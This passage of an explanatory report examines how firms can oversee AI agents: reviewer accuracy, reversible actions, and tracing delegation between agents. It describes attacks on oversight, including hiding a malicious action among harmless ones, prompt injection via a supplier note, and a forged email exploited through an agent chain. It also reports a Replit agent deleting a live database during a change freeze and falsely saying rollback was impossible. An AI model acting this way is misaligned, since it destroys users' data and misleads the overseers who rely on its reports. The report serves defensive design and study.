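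An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time when the software sent most routine actions to the reviewer, but never when it sent about a quarter of them. A thief could try the same on the accounts manager by sending dozens of slightly odd but genuine-looking invoices before the forged one. The rule that sends small, odd payments to the manager would then help the thief, unless the firm treats a sudden rush of odd invoices as a warning.

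Turan also reports that the reviewers, which were language models playing three roles, only moderately agreed on which of the 125 actions were risky. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious role labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Because the reviewers weren't human, a firm can't use the agreement figure to predict how often its staff would disagree. But human reviewers with different attitudes to risk might well split in a similar way, and if they do, a firm has to decide which actions they should refuse before it can judge how well they review.

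### Showing what an action would do

Some reviewers miss harm because the approval request doesn't show it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

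They tested four ways of displaying such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, whom they recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one display and decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, which gives 960 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
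| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display, for instance, shows that the attachment contains material from the raw invoices and that sending it would give the auditor that material. The reviewer still has to compare this with the original instruction.

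Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of arranging them is uncertain. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the consequence display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The display didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such cases with the log and the same number with the consequence display.

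Other work also suggests better displays have limits. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when reviewing long records of an agent's actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that an interface designed for those studies to help people find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

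Even with the plainest display, the volunteers refused 45% of malicious requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the volunteers only had to review requests, and half of the requests they saw were malicious. The accounts manager might see one forged invoice a year. People tend to stop looking for something that rare, so the volunteers' results are probably close to the best a firm could expect.

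People who saw the consequence display also turned down about 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a manager who reviewed 400 payments a day would hold up 57 genuine ones. A manager who reviewed only the 40 large payments a year would make about six unnecessary phone calls to suppliers, which is easy to accept. Detailed displays therefore suit a checkpoint that a firm uses rarely.

### Why a low override rate proves little

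Many firms will try to check their reviewers by counting how often they disagree with the agent. IMDA recommends tracking this override rate and cautions that a low one "may signal" rubber-stamping. The word "may" is important. Let *p* be the share of the agent's proposals that are bad, *c* the share of bad proposals that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of good ones that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

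override rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The firm observes only the left side. Suppose that the reviewer never rejects a good payment, so *f* is zero, and consider two firms whose agents each propose 400 payments a day:

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad payments proposed** | 4 (1%) | 40 (10%) |
| **Share the reviewer catches** | 100% | 10% |
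| **Overrides** | 4 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| **Bad payments released** | 0 | 36 |

Both firms record an override rate of 1%. A falling rate is ambiguous in the same way, so the decline among the 400 code reviewers is hard to interpret.

Weber and Taneja's correction rate has the same weakness, as they acknowledge. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, an agent that gets 8% of its work wrong will have a correction rate of 1.1%, which is under a 3% ceiling. The firm would then reduce review of an agent that needs more of it.

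Careless approvals can also make the agent worse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often treat people's approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their decisions could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This risk is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it in deployed agents.

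### Testing the reviewers

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks prove that reviewers actually assess the actions they approve. If a person approves everything as a formality, they argue, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the bank's policy states. Banks would record how long reviewers take to respond and how often they edit and reject proposals, check whether the screen shows what an action will affect, and have someone re-examine a sample of past decisions.

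IMDA treats short response times as a possible sign of fatigue or automation bias, but long ones don't necessarily mean careful review. The code reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study took longer to respond as they gained experience, with the median rising from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half, probably because requests were waiting in a queue. They also commented less. A firm should therefore measure how long the reviewer has the request open, although reviewers can easily fake this by leaving the window open. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be worse. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who resolved a hidden fault spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading.

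At an emergency checkpoint, how quickly someone intervenes matters more than how quickly they start reviewing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

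The planted errors that Weber and Taneja recommend are a more direct test. The share that the reviewer catches estimates *c*, which the override rate alone doesn't reveal. Suppose a firm slips 50 forged invoices into the manager's queue over several months and the manager catches ten. Then *c* is about 20%. If the manager overrides 1% of real payments and rarely rejects good ones, about 5% of the agent's payments are bad and the firm is releasing four-fifths of those. The estimate is rough, since ten catches out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%, but even 33% would be alarming.

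Other industries already test reviewers with planted cases. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US airport security agency adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI companies' monitoring software flags. They also warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

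Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The participants who caught half of the hidden faults right after a visible failure offer a little support for this, if the firm promptly tells reviewers what they missed. The payment system must block a planted payment even if the manager approves it. The planted cases should be ones that any competent reviewer would refuse, such as an invoice with altered bank details, so that a miss can't be a difference of opinion.

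The method works least well at the invoice firm's most important checkpoint, the approval of large payments, because there are so few of them. Five planted forgeries a year would make up one in nine requests, enough to make the manager suspicious. Catching all five would also prove little, since a manager who catches only 55% of forgeries has a 5% chance of doing so. The firm could run more tests in a separate exercise, but the manager would then know they were tests.

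Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes, and having a second person check long runs of approvals. They tested neither idea. Rotation might help if reviewers grow careless as they get used to an agent, but a manager who has dealt with a supplier for years is more likely to notice that an invoice looks wrong. A firm could rotate among people who all know the suppliers, if it still employs enough of them. Mitchell and colleagues would have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge it, and would bar anyone from reviewing an agent if they gain from having its work approved. In the invoice firm, that rules out a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on fast deliveries.

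All this amounts to close surveillance of employees. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could reuse the data to rate staff, and that employees will try to improve whatever number the firm watches. If the firm punishes low override rates, for instance, a reviewer can raise theirs by rejecting a few harmless payments every day. Hsu and colleagues therefore call for labour protections and safeguards against using the data to punish staff, and say that the thresholds still need testing in real workplaces. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed test lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

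## Whether agents' actions, and delegation itself, can be undone

Reviewers miss many harmful actions, so a firm also needs ways to repair the damage. A reversibility requirement lets an agent act alone only where the firm can do that. In the strictest sense, an action *a* is reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

Undoing an action *a* means taking a second action, *a*⁻¹, that leaves everything as if neither had happened. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies this definition to agents and separates an agent's working context from its changes to the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the outside world.

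Little office work passes the strict test, so *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into four classes, all found in the invoice agent's work. Deleting a draft payment restores the earlier state exactly. A wrong ledger entry needs compensation, meaning a second entry that cancels the first while both stay in the books. Paying the wrong supplier calls for a difficult recovery, because the firm has to ask for the money back. Sending a supplier's bank details to a stranger is irreversible.

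According to *Can You Undo It?*, a firm needs more than an undo command to justify autonomy. It also needs the relevant earlier state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery procedure, and protection for work that people have done since. It must not count irreversible outside effects as restorable.

### Methods for undoing actions

A *dry run* works out what an action would do without doing it. The invoice agent could list tomorrow's payments and their totals before sending any. A dry run leaves nothing to undo, but it can't undo the real run that follows, and its forecast may be out of date by then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a check goes stale unless the software ties it to the exact version of the record that was checked. If a clerk pays an invoice by hand after the dry run, the agent may pay it again.

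With *staged writes*, the agent makes its changes in a separate layer, and somebody applies them later. Safin and Balta give the example of a pending case note that a caseworker can amend before submitting. Staging cannot take back anything the agent read or sent elsewhere. Its protection also ends when somebody applies the changes, whether or not they reviewed them.

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system at one moment, and *rollback* returns the system to it. Rolling the ledger back to Monday night removes the agent's bad entries from Tuesday along with everyone else's good ones. It doesn't bring back money that left the bank on Tuesday, and because the restored ledger no longer shows those payments, the agent may send them again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites several 2026 systems papers that identify this danger. The remedy is a separate record of what has already gone out.

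*Soft deletion* hides a record and erases it only after a set period, like the recycle bin on a computer. It doesn't protect a record that the agent overwrites, and it fails if the agent has permission to empty the bin. Overwriting is common. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, writes account for 44% of the harmful operations and deletions for 39%.

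A *holding period* delays an action that would be hard to reverse later. For example, a bank transfer is easy to cancel while it waits in a queue, but the hold doesn't help once the transfer has been sent.

*Compensating transactions* offset an action with a new one. Database designers have used them since 1987, when Garcia-Molina and Salem described the *saga* pattern, which splits a long process into steps and gives each one a compensating step. Suppose the invoice agent reserves the money, marks the invoice as paid and tells the supplier to expect a transfer, and the bank then rejects the transfer. The software would send the supplier a correction, mark the invoice as unpaid and release the money, in that order, but the supplier would already have read the first message. Compensation may also depend on someone else's cooperation. A thief won't return an overpayment, for example, while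 an honest supplier will credit it against the next invoice.

### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

All six methods work on records and transactions. People and other firms may act on a mistake before anybody corrects it, and restoring the record doesn't reverse what they did. IMDA similarly notes that contracts and sales are hard to reverse because they trigger further obligations. For example, if the invoice agent wrongly tells a supplier that the firm has cancelled an order, a clerk can reinstate the order in seconds, but the supplier may already have sold the parts to another customer, in which case the factory has to wait for more.

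An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy while talking to a customer. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the bot but had to refund $880, according to Ivanova (2025), *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. Correcting the bot's answer for later customers would not have removed this customer's claim.

Disclosure is the hardest consequence to repair, since nobody can make a person forget what they have read. A firm can limit the harm from some disclosures by acting quickly, for instance by replacing a leaked password, but it has no similar remedy if an agent emails employees' salaries to the whole company. Reversibility requirements therefore have to cover reading and sending information as well as changing records. Even an agent that can only read may need approval to open the most sensitive files.

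### A 24-hour hold on payments

Suppose the firm holds each of the invoice agent's payments for 24 hours before the bank sends it. At 400 payments a day averaging $600, about $240,000 is waiting at any moment. The hold gives the firm a chance to catch some kinds of error:

| Error | Can the firm catch it during the hold? |
|---|---|
| The agent pays the same invoice twice | Yes, if software compares waiting payments with each other and with earlier ones |
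| A $20,000 bill arrives as five invoices of $4,000 | Yes, if somebody looks at the day's total for each supplier |
| The warehouse recorded a delivery that never came | Only if the warehouse corrects its record within the day |
| A faulty update makes the agent approve everything | Yes, if an alarm goes off or a person notices the jump in payments |
| The agent overpays every supplier by 3% | Probably not, since each payment looks normal |
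| A dishonest supplier delivers goods that fail after a month | No |

The delay itself costs little. Most invoices allow weeks for payment, so the agent can usually start a day earlier. The hold costs money when a bill is urgent or offers an early-payment discount. If 20 invoices a day each lose a 2% discount worth $12, the firm loses $240 a day.

The 24-hour hold is worth its cost of $240 a day only if the firm uses the time to catch enough bad payments. Suppose 1% of the payments are bad, or four a day totaling $2,400, and the firm never recovers money once it has left. The hold then breaks even if the firm catches 10% of the bad payments, which saves $240. If a nightly check catches half, the firm saves $1,200 a day for the same $240, before counting the cost of the check.

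Holding a payment for 24 hours saves the firm nothing if nobody checks it during that time. Many errors are discovered after the payment goes out, when a supplier queries the amount or the bank statement doesn't match the books. The hold delays those discoveries by a day too, so the firm loses the same money a day later, plus any discounts lost to the delay.

A hold also limits the damage if the agent goes badly wrong and the firm finds out quickly. With a daily cap of $300,000, an agent that misbehaves for *d* days can pay out at most *d* × $300,000. With a one-day hold, and *d* of at least one, the limit becomes

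maximum outflow = (*d* − 1) × $300,000

If the firm notices within a day, it loses nothing instead of up to $300,000. If it takes ten days, it can still lose $2.7 million instead of $3 million. The agent must also be unable to shorten the hold. Exempting urgent invoices would leave a gap, because fraudsters often claim that a payment is urgent.

### Damaged files and a deleted database

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives some idea of how often people can recover from agents' mistakes in practice. Its 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Of the 207 that describe actual harm or a working attack, some say whether the user could recover. Among those:

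- 40% were unrecoverable: 23% were total losses, such as personal files without a backup, and 17% were partial losses.
- 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups.
- 31% were easy to repair, often with one command.

People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower than 40%. But these were mostly coding agents, and programmers have better undo tools than people in almost any other profession. An accounts department with older software may be able to undo less.

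The study also shows why a backup isn't always enough. In 42% of the cases with harm, the damage reached beyond the project folder, where a tool that tracks only the project's files would miss it. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. In 68% of the cases where the reports describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11% it gave a false account, which in one case included made-up recovery steps.

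In the best-known false account, an agent said a deleted database could not be recovered when it could. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried rollback anyway and it worked, according to his posts cited in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

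Replit's documentation at the time, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin could have checked the agent's answer against it, and he later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. Neon, which supplied databases for Replit's apps, typically kept their history for up to seven days, so an owner who believed such a claim and tried a rollback only two weeks later might have found nothing to restore.

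An agent that wrongly reports an action as reversible would do more harm, since a firm might allow the action because of that report. In either case, the firm has to check for itself by restoring a test copy before it relies on the undo function, and repeat the test when the product changes. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent only plans. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and restoring the live database is a separate procedure. Someone who remembers the 2025 rules could now expect a rollback to restore data that it leaves unchanged.

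### Agents with an undo function

Researchers have built several systems that let agents reverse their own work. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier ones. SagaLLM uses a language model to write the compensating steps when it sets up a workflow, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a separate "undo agent" reverses them if the system's state has worsened. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so a person can inspect them before approving it. An accounts manager approving a payment, for example, would see that the only way to recover the money is to ask the recipient for it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can try something else.

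Measured results are much rarer than designs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found rollback in 27 of 435 works but no measurement of how well systems recover. It proposes injecting faults, then recording how often recovery succeeds, how much data is lost and what resources it uses. Database engineers already set targets for measures like these.

The file-damage study does include a test of YoloFS, a file system its researchers built. YoloFS stages every change an agent makes and takes a snapshot after each command. The researchers gave Claude Code (running on Sonnet 4.6) 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it received a list of the changed files after each command,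 and in eight tasks it recognised the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot on its own.

In the other three, the agent accepted the damage as normal. One deployment script, for instance, copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. YoloFS kept the changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them. With both safeguards, no damage reached the real files in any of the 11 tasks, though in the last three the user would have had to notice the damage. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time, against 98% without YoloFS, and needed the user's input less than half as often.

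These results are encouraging for file work, but they come from only 11 tasks in tiny projects of 10 to 41 lines of code each. A deleted file is easy to spot in a project that small, whereas a wrong payment would look the same as a right one in a list of the day's changes. YoloFS cannot undo an agent's reading of a secret, so it asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. Undo functions can therefore replace many approvals of changes, but access to secrets still needs a decision beforehand.

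Letting agents reverse actions also carries some risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites evidence that the same intervention rescues some runs and disrupts others. An invoice agent that mistook a correct payment for an error might cancel it and leave a supplier unpaid. If a language model generates the agent's compensating steps, those steps can also contain errors.

### Taking the work back from agents

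Suppose all of this works, and the firm can reverse anything the invoice agent does. After three years, it decides to stop using the agent because the vendor has tripled its price or a new model has become unreliable. A clerk takes ten minutes to process an invoice from scratch, so 400 a day would require more than eight full-time clerks. The firm has kept two, who can process 96 a day, so the backlog grows by 304 invoices each working day. If hiring and training more clerks takes three months, or about 60 working days, the backlog reaches 18,240 invoices worth nearly $11 million.

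Undoing the agent's past payments would not restore the clerks' skills. A rollback restores only what the software recorded, and the clerks got no practice on the invoices the agent handled. A firm can therefore reverse every action the agent took and still be unable to reverse the delegation.

IMDA's framework treats the loss of staff skills as a risk to business continuity. Agents tend to take over entry-level tasks, which are how new staff learn the job. Employees may then lose basic operational knowledge and be unable to run a critical process by hand when the agent fails. IMDA advises firms to identify the core capabilities of each job and give people enough training and real work to maintain those capabilities. It doesn't specify how much is enough or how a firm would test whether it is.

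Records can also go missing. An experienced clerk knows that one supplier always bills freight separately and that another once sent a false invoice. An agent may store the same facts in a form that only its vendor's product can use. The agent's action log shows that it paid a bill, but may not include enough detail about an exception for a new clerk to apply it.

Dayos, the Singapore company that replaced its IT ticketing system, shows that an agent's actions can be reversible even when the delegation is harder to undo. According to IMDA's case study, every action its agent takes alone is reversible. But the company retired the old system within 45 days, so going back would mean setting up a replacement. The danger is probably small, because the tasks are simple, other ticketing systems are for sale and Dayos's engineers still handle the harder tickets. A firm that hands over its credit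 decisions or accounts for several years would have much more to rebuild.

### What happened at Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna used AI to reduce its need for outside customer-service agents, a less dramatic change than the one people often cite, in which it replaced its customer-service staff with AI, regretted it and had to hire them back. Klarna launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024 and announced that it did the work of 700 full-time human agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained that outside companies supplied these agents, and that the number Klarna needed had fallen from about 3,000 to a little over 2,000. Klarna had cut around 800 of its own jobs in 2022, before the chatbot, and he said that none of those were in customer service.

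In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Ivanova reports that the new recruitment was then a pilot of two freelancers with flexible hours, and that a spokesperson still called the company "AI-first". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped the pilot would eventually replace the "few thousand human agents" Klarna still outsourced.

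Klarna then continued to automate. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that by November 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, by the company's count. Quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million, but active users had grown 32%, so the cost per user fell. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 as people left.

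An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had laid off service staff with institutional knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with Siemiatkowski's statement that they worked for suppliers, although suppliers' staff can also take knowledge with them when they leave. Klarna denies that customer satisfaction fell after the launch, and no independent figures show whether it did.

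The case is therefore poor evidence that delegation is irreversible. Klarna could promise customers a person because a few thousand people were still answering them, and it bought their work in a market where other firms hired the same kind of staff. A firm would find it much harder to promise this if neither it nor its competitors had kept anyone.

### Keeping a way back

A sceptic could argue that a firm doesn't need its clerks back. If an invoice agent performs poorly, the firm can buy another, which is usually quicker than training eight people. Telephone companies, similarly, don't keep switchboard operators in case automatic exchanges fail. The argument is good for ordinary commercial risks, provided that the firm keeps its supplier records and payment rules in a form that a different product can read.

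Changing vendors helps less if the rival products run on the same underlying model and share its faults. It also doesn't address gradual disempowerment, because the work stays with AI. A firm that wants people to be able to take back control has to keep some people who can do the work.

The invoice firm could do this with fairly little staff time. If clerks processed 5% of the invoices without the agent, they would handle 20 a day, which would take 200 minutes, less than half of one clerk's day. The invoices should be a random sample that includes difficult ones, because a clerk who handles only easy ones won't learn to deal with the rest. The firm still couldn't process all 400 daily invoices without the agent, but it would have people who could train temporary staff. Once a year, it could switch the agent off for a day and measure how many invoices its staff process correctly, just as it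 would test a backup by restoring it.

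## Auditing how far authority is passed from agent to agent

A firm that wants to take work back from an agent first has to know which agents are doing it. This gets harder once agents can delegate parts of a task to other agents, which can delegate in turn. The accounts manager then approves only the original instruction, and an agent the manager has never heard of acts on it.

Delegation depth is the number of hand-offs between the responsible person and the agent that acts. Suppose the accounts manager tells the invoice agent to clear the week's invoices (depth 1). One invoice gives a different bank account from the one on file, so the invoice agent asks a supplier-checking agent to resolve the mismatch (depth 2). The checking agent finds an email announcing the new account, does not detect that it is forged, and tells a sub-agent that maintains supplier records for the purchasing department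 to update the file (depth 3). The sub-agent enters the new account number, and the invoice agent pays the thief $4,800.

The firm had barred the invoice agent from changing bank details, and the agent never changed any. The checking agent only made a request. The sub-agent had a valid login and edited supplier records every day. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices. The inbox contains a message requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the sub-agent pays.

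### How conditions get lost

Agents often shorten a task when they pass it on, and a condition can be lost in the summary. If each hand-off keeps a condition with probability *q*, the chance that it survives *n* hand-offs is *q*^*n*. At a hypothetical 95% per hand-off, a condition has an 86% chance of surviving three hand-offs and a 77% chance of surviving five.

Real instructions usually contain several conditions. If the manager sets four, and agents lose them independently, all four remain after five hand-offs only 36% of the time. Losses probably aren't independent, since an agent that summarises heavily may drop several conditions at once, and an agent further down may have the same rule in its own instructions. Still, a condition that exists only in prose becomes less reliable with each hand-off.

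In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) connect this to the "zone of indifference", a term from management research for the instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. Current AI models comply with nearly anything that doesn't break a hard rule, so in a long chain each agent may pass a misunderstanding along. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to verify them. The checking agent in the example should have done so, but this remedy depends on the agent's judgment, and a forged email is designed to look unambiguous. A firm can rely more on conditions that stay attached to the permission as it is passed on, provided that software enforces them.

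### Recording who acts for whom

A traceable chain starts with a separate identity for each agent. Services today often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The bank's records would show a payment by the accounts manager even if the agent sent it.

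IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically, and that the firm record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. The firm should also tie the identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A firm could follow this last recommendation and still be unable to name a person, for example if it tied the record-editing sub-agent to the checking agent and the checking agent to the purchasing department.

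The agent needs a *token*, a digital pass that it shows to a service when it asks for something. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. South and colleagues favour a version in which the token names both the user who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. If the task passes through several agents, the service at the end has to be able to verify the whole path back to the user, not just the identity of the last agent.

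*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes *ownership* from *delegation*, which can be confused when a log records only one name. Ownership links an agent to the person responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a particular permission for a limited time. An investigator needs both names because the purchasing manager may own the sub-agent that edited a record, while the accounts manager started the task that led to the edit.

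Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a person intended what eventually happened. Even with a complete set of signatures, the record would show that the accounts manager started the payment run, but not that the manager wanted anyone to change a bank account.

### Permissions that can shrink but not grow

If an agent can pass on only what it holds itself, authority can't grow on the way down. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the rule in a form that software can apply. In simplified notation,

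*S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₋₁ ⊓ *R*ᵢ

where *S*ᵢ is what the agent at depth *i* may do on this task, *S*ᵢ₋₁ is what the agent (or person) above it may do, and *R*ᵢ is what its own role allows. The symbol ⊓ means the overlap between the two. The surrounding system calculates it, so an agent can't award itself more. For the bank-details case, the result would be:

| Agent | What its role allows | What it may do on this task |
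|---|---|---|
| **Invoice agent** | Read invoices and supplier records; pay up to $5,000 | The same |
| **Supplier-checking agent** | Read supplier records and contracts | Read supplier records |
| **Record-editing sub-agent** | Read and change supplier records | Read supplier records |

The sub-agent can still edit records when the purchasing department asks, but not when the task came from the invoice agent. So the theft fails even though no agent recognises the forged email.

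The table also shows a drawback, which is that the checking agent loses access to contracts it may need because the invoice agent can't read them. The firm could let the invoice agent read contracts too, but if it does this for every specialist, the agent at the top ends up with all their powers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may grant to others. A firm could use such a rule to let the invoice agent pass on the right to read contracts without holding it, although this departs from strict shrinking and somebody would have to check each exception.

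An agent can narrow a token in two main ways. It can ask a central server for a more restricted token each time it delegates, which takes longer but lets the firm control everything from one place. Or it can use a format such as macaroons or Biscuits, which lets any holder add restrictions to a token without contacting the issuer. This suits agents that work across many systems, but makes the tokens harder to cancel.

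A limit on depth is simple to add to either method. The system counts the hand-offs and refuses the next one once the chain reaches the maximum. *Bounded Agents* includes a depth limit in every session. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, requires systems to check the entire chain and reduce permissions at each step, but makes a maximum length optional.

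### Cancelling a whole chain

Suppose the accounts manager notices something odd and cancels the payment run. The invoice agent stops, but the agents below it may still hold valid tokens. South and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved, particularly for tokens whose permissions agents have narrowed without contacting the issuer. Emerging standards let one system quickly notify others that a user has withdrawn access, but they work only if every system in the chain listens for the message.

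Because the cancellation of a permission may arrive late, South and colleagues suggest limiting how many times an agent can use it. An agent that acts once a second can take 3,600 actions with a token that lasts an hour, but only 20 with a token limited to 20 lookups. Like a spending cap, the limit has to apply to the combined use of all the agents in the chain.

Surapani and colleagues propose a test that a firm could run itself. A user gives an agent permission to query a database for an hour, then cancels it after 45 minutes. Queries made before the cancellation must work, a query at minute 50 must fail, and the system must deal with any query still running when the user cancels. For payments, the last requirement is the hardest because the money may already have left. A holding period before payment gives the cancellation time to arrive.

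Cancelling a token leaves the agent's account in place. When a firm retires an agent or suspects that an attacker controls it, South and colleagues recommend deleting its identity from every connected system. Otherwise, old access rights can remain and let an attacker in.

### Chains that leave the firm

These methods work best inside one organisation, where a single system issues the identities and keeps the logs. If the checking agent hires an outside company's agent to verify the supplier, that company may not want to reveal which other agents it uses.

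Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent monitor the one directly below it and send a signed report upwards. The firm then checks how well its contractor supervises others, without watching the subcontractor itself. The contractor remains liable for the whole job and has to recover any loss from its own subcontractor. This resembles ordinary commercial contracting and has the same weakness, because the firm depends on reports from a contractor with a reason to make its work look good. Tomašev and colleagues would have an independent party certify the contractor's monitoring.

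Forgery is another risk. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who steals the key of the agent lower in the chain. If only that agent signs the record, the attacker can invent an instruction from above. If both agents must sign each hand-off, the false record fails because it lacks the upper agent's signature. The paper concludes that simple linked records are enough inside one trusted system, but that hand-offs between organisations need both signatures. Neither method stops an attacker from taking over an agent, though both make it possible to work out afterwards what happened.

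### What an audit would measure

With these records, a firm could audit its delegation much as it audits its accounts. Four measures would cover most of what it needs to know:

| Measure | How the firm would find it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Distribution of depth** | Count the hand-offs behind each action, with payments and record changes listed separately | Important actions at depths that nobody planned |
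| **Share of actions traceable to a named person** | Pick actions at random and follow each one back | The trail ends at a shared login, a department or another agent |
| **Agents without an owner** | Compare active logins with the list of agents and the current staff list | The owner left the firm in March |
| **Permissions wider than the task** | Compare what each agent can do with what its work requires | An agent that only checks records can also edit them |

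An average would hide the deepest actions, which are the most important part of the depth figures. Suppose the firm's agents take 10,000 actions in a week: 7,000 at depth 1, 2,400 at depth 2, 500 at depth 3 and 100 at depth 4. The average depth is only 1.37, but if 30 of the 100 deepest actions changed bank details, the firm has an urgent problem.

To test traceability, the auditor should sample payments from the bank's and ledger's records, not from the agents' own logs. Surapani and colleagues warn of "shadow agents", which employees set up without registering. These agents may use a borrowed password or a shared key, so a sample from the official logs would miss their payments and overstate the share that can be traced. If the auditor can trace 190 of 200 sampled payments to a person, the true share is probably between 91% and 97%. Even at 97%, about 60 of every 2,000 weekly payments could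 not be traced to anyone responsible.

Surapani and colleagues give only one figure on current practice. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their computing environments. A firm in the other 72% may still trace most of what its agents do. Surapani and colleagues treat such surveys as only indicative because of possible selection bias and commercial interests.

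Firms accumulate agents that have no owner. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents "agent sprawl" and recommends a central catalogue that issues every agent's identity and permissions, so that the firm can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. Surapani and colleagues add that heavy paperwork drives employees to build agents in secret. The catalogue will therefore probably be more complete if registering an agent is quick and requires few approvals.

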